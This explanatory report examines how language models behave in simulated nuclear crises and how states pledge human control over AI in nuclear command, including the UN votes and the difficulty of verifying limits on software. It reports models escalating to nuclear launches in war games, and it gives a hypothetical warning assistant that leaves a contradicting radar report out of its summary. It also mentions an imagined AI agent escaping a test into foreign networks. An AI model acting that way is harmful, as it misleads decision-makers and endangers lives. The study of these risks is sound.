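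Researchers tested ways to reduce escalation by Mistral-7B, a small language model, in simulated crises. They first lowered its *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Lowering it from 1 to almost 0 reduced the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33. At the original temperature, asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting reduced the score to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear attacks. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation made little difference.

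Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their evidence is too narrow to support that. They did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that recommended talks during an invasion would have scored well. Their result also shows that the advice depends heavily on the prompt, and whoever writes it may not want to calm the crisis. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports 3,604 simulated games about a dispute over Greenland, in which coercive wording increased escalation in all eight models. Models responded less uniformly when Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option. The rate of nuclear options rose significantly in only three of eight models, and by at most 8.3 percentage points.

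Even the language of the prompt can matter. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of Touchent's English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Touchent then told the model which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English more than doubled the launch rate, an effect that an officer writing a prompt would probably not expect.

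Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries associations from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The model did mention moral costs more often in Japanese, although the prompt did not mention morality. But it also never launched in the French runs when it was winning, and five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language. Translating a prompt into Japanese is therefore not a dependable safeguard.

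*The Prompt War* (2025) argues that long games between models cannot isolate what drives a decision, because each move affects everything after it. It proposes giving a model the same text many times with small changes to a few factors. This method could test Payne's result about deadlines. Running the regime game with and without its time limit, and changing nothing else, would show how much of the change in GPT-5.2's behavior came from the deadline.

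### Comparison with human experts

A high rate of nuclear threats by language models would mean less if human experts made them just as often. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the scenarios they gave the models, but Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared experts with models in *Human vs. Machine*. They gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a US-China crisis near the Taiwan Strait, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate similar teams. In the first part, the teams set rules for an American carrier group surrounded by Chinese militia boats. In the second, they planned a response after an American AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

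Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models were not closer to human behaviour. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon pick targets, but all three models were also more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not simply more warlike. Payne's summary that the models were significantly more aggressive than the humans is stronger than Lamparth and colleagues' own claim that they *can* be.

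The simulated teams also differed from real ones by maintaining what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony" in their discussions. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A real staff is useful partly because its members disagree. A leader who consulted a simulated staff might take its agreement to mean that nobody could find an objection.

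All these models are dated. Those in Lamparth's study are at least two years old, and the developers of Payne's three have since released more capable ones. In August 2026, Touchent was testing Claude Sonnet 4.6, where Payne had used Sonnet 4. Newer models may be more restrained, or better at winning games that reward escalation, and the old rates don't show which. Several generations of models have behaved differently depending on wording and rules, so that pattern is more likely to last than any particular percentage.

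### Should leaders use them?

Marcus Holmes of William & Mary and Nicholas Wheeler of the University of Birmingham think AI could help leaders understand an opponent in a nuclear crisis. According to Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, they value its unemotional perspective and its ability to sort through several possible motives. For example, a president who received mixed signals from a rival could ask a model for every motive that could explain them. But Holmes and Wheeler insist that AI should not replace human judgement, because it cannot feel the fear or trust that influences leaders.

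Payne's games offer this idea some support. The models reasoned at length about their opponents' beliefs, and Claude's forecasts came within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66 per cent of the time. But the models' forecasts failed at some of the most important moments. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide a real strike, but still predicted another threat and lost to a nuclear attack. The models were also predicting other models, not people. Lamparth's simulated pacifists and sociopaths all behaved alike, which is a bad sign for anyone who wants a model to imitate a particular foreign leader.

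Leo Keay, in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, wants to use models to explore how a war might escalate rather than predict whether it will. He runs hundreds of simulations of conflicts such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. In these, nuclear use tends to begin when a state is about to lose a conventional war, well before its survival is at risk, and usually stays limited. Keay thinks Payne's abstract games reveal little about real escalation.

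Unstable answers make a model a poor adviser, but they are useful here because the purpose is variety. A path that appears in only three runs out of 500 may still be one that planners had overlooked. That does not mean it has a 0.6 per cent chance of happening, since the frequency depends on the model and the prompt. Keay is reassured by similar patterns in his exercises with human players. However, he also gave his model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

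A model might also give a president more options. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating on conditions, a sensible option that the original choice between cooperating and refusing had left out. But Payne's models could choose from eight kinds of concession and never used any. A staff that wanted a full range of options would probably have to ask for concessions explicitly.

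Johnson, who worried that decision support would erode commanders' judgement, also argues that detailed and emotionally powerful scenarios from generative AI can make nuclear escalation seem normal and create false certainty about what a rival's ambiguous act means. If each side then prepares for the crisis its own software has described, those preparations may cause it.

Vivid scenarios can mislead because each added step makes a story less likely but may make it easier to picture. If a story about escalation has five steps, and each has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about a 3 per cent chance of coming true. A president who has read ten such stories may find war more plausible without having learned anything about the rival. Human planners also write frightening scenarios, but a model can produce hundreds in an afternoon, all fluent and apparently well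 informed.

Johnson's argument is mostly conceptual, and he illustrates it with fictional crises. But he also cites a Taiwan war game that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, in which leaders delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. He thinks such caution could raise tensions when a commander needs speed. In a nuclear crisis, though, a leader might need that pause to question the software.

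### Measuring the effect on people

To settle this dispute, researchers would have to measure how a model's advice affects the people who receive it. They could give teams of officials and officers the same crisis and have each team record a decision. They would then randomly assign some teams to get advice from a model, some to get the same advice from a human expert, and the rest to get only more time to think. The advice would urge a threat in half the cases and patience in the other half. Every team would then decide again.

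The researchers should also hide the rival's intentions from the teams, with the rival planning an attack in half the games and bluffing in the other half. They could then count both needless strikes and attacks that the teams failed to see coming. A lower rate of escalation alone would not prove that advice had helped, for the same reason that Elbaum and Panter's lower scores do not. To test Holmes and Wheeler's idea, the researchers could compare how well teams judged the rival's intentions before and after the model listed possible motives. To test Johnson's, they could give some teams a vivid story and others the same facts as a plain list.

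Such an experiment would need about 290 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent in the share choosing force. With Lamparth's 48 teams split into two groups, researchers could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 30 per cent against 70. Comparing each team's decisions before and after the advice would reduce the number of participants needed. Testing individuals instead of teams would too, but it would be less realistic because a real president does not decide alone.

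Experiments on military judgement already cover parts of this design. In a study by Tossell and colleagues, cadets often changed a decision about soldiers' and civilians' lives after hearing advice, whether it came from a robot or a human. Kahn and colleagues tested how cadets used advice to identify aircraft. But neither group had to decide whether to escalate a confrontation between nuclear powers. Kahn and colleagues also warn that standard procedures could do harm by calling for more trust in software than its accuracy justifies, even if staff are not biased. A trial could test this by requiring some teams to write a justification whenever they reject the model's advice, and others whenever they accept it.

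## What states have promised about human control

The main public pledges by nuclear-armed states commit them to human control over nuclear weapons. The pledges differ in how much of the work before a launch they cover, but none would stop a leader from consulting a language model in a crisis.

### What each promise covers

The broadest wording comes from the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The United States, Britain and France used nearly the same words that year in a paper for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) quotes both, along with two narrower pledges.

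The word "informing" is important because missile warnings, assessments of a rival's intentions and lists of options all inform a decision. But a human has to be involved only in "critical" actions, and nobody has published a list of these. Lin, a Stanford researcher, thinks it unclear whether the loop includes assessing early warnings or recommending targets.

Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of how it used AI. That clearly covers the prime minister's decision, but it may not cover the work of the officer who reads the radar. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which leaves out everything that happens before the decision.

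American law is narrower than the posture review. Congress declared in the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of orders and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. The declaration covers the steps between a president's order and a launch, but not how sensor data reaches the president. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and judgement as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress has not passed them, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

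The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the Biden administration asked other states to endorse, covers military AI in general. Its first version, in February 2023, repeated the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed later that year left it out. Lin points out that each state can decide for itself what the declaration's key words, such as "responsible" and "appropriate", mean.

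| Commitment | What people must control | Does it cover warning, assessments and options? | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision | Yes, where they count as critical | Not formally withdrawn, as far as is publicly known, but a president can replace it |
| US-British-French paper, 2022 | The same, for "sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Yes, where they count as critical | Still French and British policy in December 2025 |
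| British defence AI strategy, 2022 | Nuclear weapons, through political leaders | Unclear | No known change |
| US defence act for 2025 | The checking of orders and the carrying out of a decision | No | In force, with no penalty attached |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Neither government is known to have withdrawn it |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No specific nuclear function | Only through general standards for military AI | Open to doubt, since its American sponsor has turned against global rules on AI |

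None of these commitments is a treaty, but even a narrow promise can be useful. If China and the United States keep to their 2024 statement, neither can build a system that launches when its sensors detect an explosion, or make the kind of computer-controlled threat that Schwartz and Horowitz tested on British MPs. The statement does not address bad advice from AI systems to the people who make the decisions.

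### One alert

In November 1979, a training tape somehow ended up in a working American warning computer and caused a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI given all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic tape produces the same readings an attack would. Someone had to use information from outside that data to discover the mistake.

Suppose the same thing happens in a state whose command centre uses AI throughout. Software combines the readings and reports a 97 per cent chance that 40 missiles are on their way. A radar crew telephones to say that its screen is empty, but a language model omits the call from its six-line summary because it conflicts with the other sources. Planning software then generates 25 responses and ranks them by how many of the state's own missiles would survive. Because this software treats the attack as certain, it counts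 every missile still in its silo as lost and ranks waiting for confirmation last. The president sees the top three responses, all of them launches, asks a general one question and chooses the second response.

The president has kept the Biden–Xi promise, because a person made the decision. The weapons also remained under political control throughout, and officers carried out the order by hand, as Congress wanted.

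Lin describes a chain much like this one, with no people in it before the leader, and says that it would technically satisfy a requirement for a human in the loop. That is right for the narrower promises, but it doesn't seem to hold for the posture review, since processing a missile warning is surely critical to informing the president. The state could still comply easily by seating an officer at each stage to press "forward". If the officers saw only what the software had produced, they would be no more likely than the president to find the tape.

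To prevent this mistake, a promise would have to address the evidence. It could require someone outside the software's chain to check the alert directly against at least one sensor. It could also require that the leader always be shown an option to wait, with the consequences of waiting if the alert is true and if it is false. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" to "in the loop" because they at least draw attention to what the person is supposed to do.

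### Russia and China

China's most specific statement is still the one from 2024. When Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he told him that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to China's official news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That sentence doesn't mention nuclear weapons or armed forces.

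Lin's collection contains no pledge from Russia. In its doctrine, Russia values uncertainty about how it would retaliate, so it may not want to make a precise promise. A public rule could also raise awkward questions about Perimeter. At the United Nations, Russia has kept military use out of its proposals on AI. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* reports that a General Assembly committee adopted a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The draft says that human rights should apply throughout the life of an AI system, but it excludes military AI.

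On the day Trump met Xi, the two also met President Putin, and all three signed a declaration that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) also lists pledges on UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of officials, but none on AI. The declaration was an obvious opportunity to extend the 2024 statement to Russia.

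In October 2026, India's delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with*. Like the Biden–Xi statement, India's statement covers only the decision itself.

### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, which Mexico had proposed. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes further than most national pledges. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, not just of the launch decision. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines explaining how they will ensure this, and to state that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.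 The preamble mentions automation bias, hallucinations and less time to respond. Although it uses the word "demands", the resolution does not bind states.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. United Nations records list the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that all the nuclear-weapon states opposed the resolution or abstained. China is not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained.

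The French and British votes are harder to explain, because the resolution itself cites the two countries' promise to keep humans involved in informing nuclear decisions. They may have objected to a demand that covers whole systems instead of "critical" actions, to the request to publish how those systems operate, or to the opening claim that only total disarmament guarantees against nuclear war, but presumably not to human control itself. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) attributes the resolution's limits partly to the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

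The United States gave a clearer reason for opposing a second, broader resolution on military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes its delegation as warning against "a global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under central control. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024. The committee approved the broader resolution by 166 votes to 5, with North Korea, Russia, Israel and Burundi also voting against. France and Britain did not oppose it, which suggests that they objected to the other resolution because of its nuclear provisions.

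The broader resolution led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes them as the first such meeting under UN auspices. The nuclear resolution put its subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. Separate negotiations on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement to keep talking. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakened result to American and Russian opposition.

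### What the American–Chinese dialogue has produced

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They published almost identical texts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The American text uses Trump's term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI".

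Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described the plans in a speech in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "in command of this technology". He spoke of the incident channel as one the governments were still setting up.

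The dialogue's most striking result is an unwritten agreement on human involvement in military AI. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports the interview, in which he also put it another way, saying that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved.

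A promise to involve people in any military decision could cover even a single target nomination or a defensive missile. If people have to be involved only in launching a major operation, the promise probably forbids nothing that the United States or China does now, since a person always gives that order. Xinhua's sentence is compatible with both versions, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement, so it is impossible to say which version Xi accepted, or whether he accepted either in those words.

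The United States has meanwhile planned for more autonomy. Frudd writes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the use of AI and drones. This expansion is consistent with the narrower promise to keep people in charge of major operations, which shows that the promise requires little.

### Why limits on software are hard to verify

Nuclear treaties worked partly because inspectors could count and measure things. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons coming from their warheads. Both sides could check the detector, and neither had to open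 a warhead.

Nothing comparable exists for AI. Researchers can examine a neural network's internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz think the methods for doing so are not yet good enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. Lin observes that satellites can detect the construction of missile silos or submarines, but that AI work goes on indoors and most of it is civilian. An inspector who visits a command centre can't tell what a computer is doing without reading the code it is running, and a determined government could disguise what the code is for.

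Inspectors could solve part of this problem by computing a digital fingerprint of an approved program, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file at all. A matching fingerprint on the next visit would prove that the file was the same, but not that the warning system was running it or that no second version existed in another building. A government could copy the real program in minutes and install it after the inspectors had left. It could also leave the program untouched and change only its permissions.

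A more thorough inspection would prove more, but it would also reveal more secrets, giving each side more reason to refuse it. Someone who knew how a warning system weighs its sensors would know which signals it ignores, and therefore how to hide an attack or fake one. Inspecting a ranking program would reveal which targets a state values and which of its own forces it expects to lose.

Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". This is probably true of a limit on what the software does, but some procedures for using it are easier to demonstrate. A state could let observers watch an exercise in which a crew receives a false alert and has to telephone a radar station before reporting it. The observers would learn that the procedure exists and that the crew knows it, but not whether anyone would follow it in a war.

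### Measures that need less checking

Verification matters more when a state can gain by cheating. A state that connects unreliable software to its own early-warning system endangers itself as well as its rival, so it has reason to avoid this even without verification. But a state can gain an advantage by secretly improving its software for tracking submarines. In the first-strike model, this means governments can be trusted more to limit errors in their own *p* than to refrain from changing a rival's *W*.

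Lin similarly expects little from agreements to give up tools that help a first strike, and more from limits that states set for themselves. Those limits depend on the rest of a state's nuclear posture. For example, a state with no missiles that an attack could destroy in their silos does not need to launch on warning, so a software error in its warning system matters less.

He lists six signs that a use of AI is less risky: mistakes have small consequences, industry already does something similar, people have time to review the output, someone can check it against the truth, the rest of the system works without it, and the damage from a failure can be limited. Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out probably meets all six. Software that combines warning data in a crisis fails at least three, because a mistake could be catastrophic, people have only minutes to review the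 output, and it cannot be tested on a real nuclear attack. The rest of the system could still work without it if officers kept a separate channel that did not use it.

Lin admits that the six criteria cannot be added together on one scale, but he says that the more of them an application meets, the more sense it makes. But a program that recommends launch options might meet four and still be a terrible idea because of the two it fails. The list also measures only risk, so it can't show whether a risky tool, such as one that looks for innocent explanations of an alarm, is worth having anyway. Lin's last principle is that AI can sometimes strengthen human control. It could help verify the identity of people entering a weapons site, or flag for human review signs that someone with access to nuclear weapons has become unreliable.

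A state's self-restraint doesn't reassure a rival that cannot see it. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, and they point to confidence-building measures, which rely on openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. The incident channel is one such measure. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy consultant Paul Triolo expects calls about AI agents that break into computer systems in the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects calls about serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a call. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks anything affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

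A call would help only if the other side believed it. Suppose a government finds malicious software in a military network and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it got there by accident. Its rival calls to say that an AI agent escaped from a test. If the rival would make that call after 90 per cent of real accidents and 30 per cent of deliberate attacks, the chance of an accident rises only to 43 per cent. If it would lie after just 5 per cent of attacks, the chance rises to 82 per cent. Honest calls about small incidents in peacetime could build trust. But a government that wanted proof would ask for the agent's logs, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival may depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

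Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed a related agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems. It is modelled on the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships and aircraft that came close to each other. A modern version could specify how an uncrewed ship should signal and how far it should keep from a submarine. Each side could see whether the other's ship obeyed, whatever program was steering it, so such rules would be much easier to enforce than a limit on software. They would not help with decision support, because its mistakes can't be seen from outside the command centre until somebody acts on them.

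Shared definitions would require even less disclosure, because a government can explain what it means by "major military action" without revealing any code. Both sides could take the 1979 false alarm caused by a training tape as a test case and say which steps a person would have to carry out, and with what evidence. If their answers differed, they would at least learn that before a crisis.

### Memory and learning

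Neither the nuclear pledges nor the General Assembly's resolution addresses what a system may remember or how it may change after it enters service. The Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets call for real-time monitoring, which might detect that a system had started to behave differently but doesn't limit what it may learn. A state could therefore keep every nuclear promise in the table while using a warning assistant with two years of notes it had written for its own use.

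A rule that a system "may not learn" would be too vague unless it named the kind of memory it covers, because a system with fixed parameters can still keep a folder of notes. The rule would also have to specify how long each kind of memory may last, who may add to it, and whether every entry must carry its source so that staff can remove a false report and the conclusions drawn from it. Finally, it would have to specify what happens after a change. A rule for warning software might require that the parameters stay fixed between approved updates, that sensor readings expire after 24 hours, that the software keep no notes of its own, and that every update go through the full set of tests again.

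Such a rule has drawbacks. A system that detected in March that low sunlight was causing errors could not correct itself until the next update, though staff could warn crews about the fault in the meantime. Different components would also need different limits, because a short limit would suit a missile tracker but not software that assesses a rival's intentions.

States could adopt these limits without a treaty, for the same reason they might restrain their other warning software. Verifying a rival's compliance would be even harder than verifying its code, because a store of notes can change every hour and would contain highly secret material.
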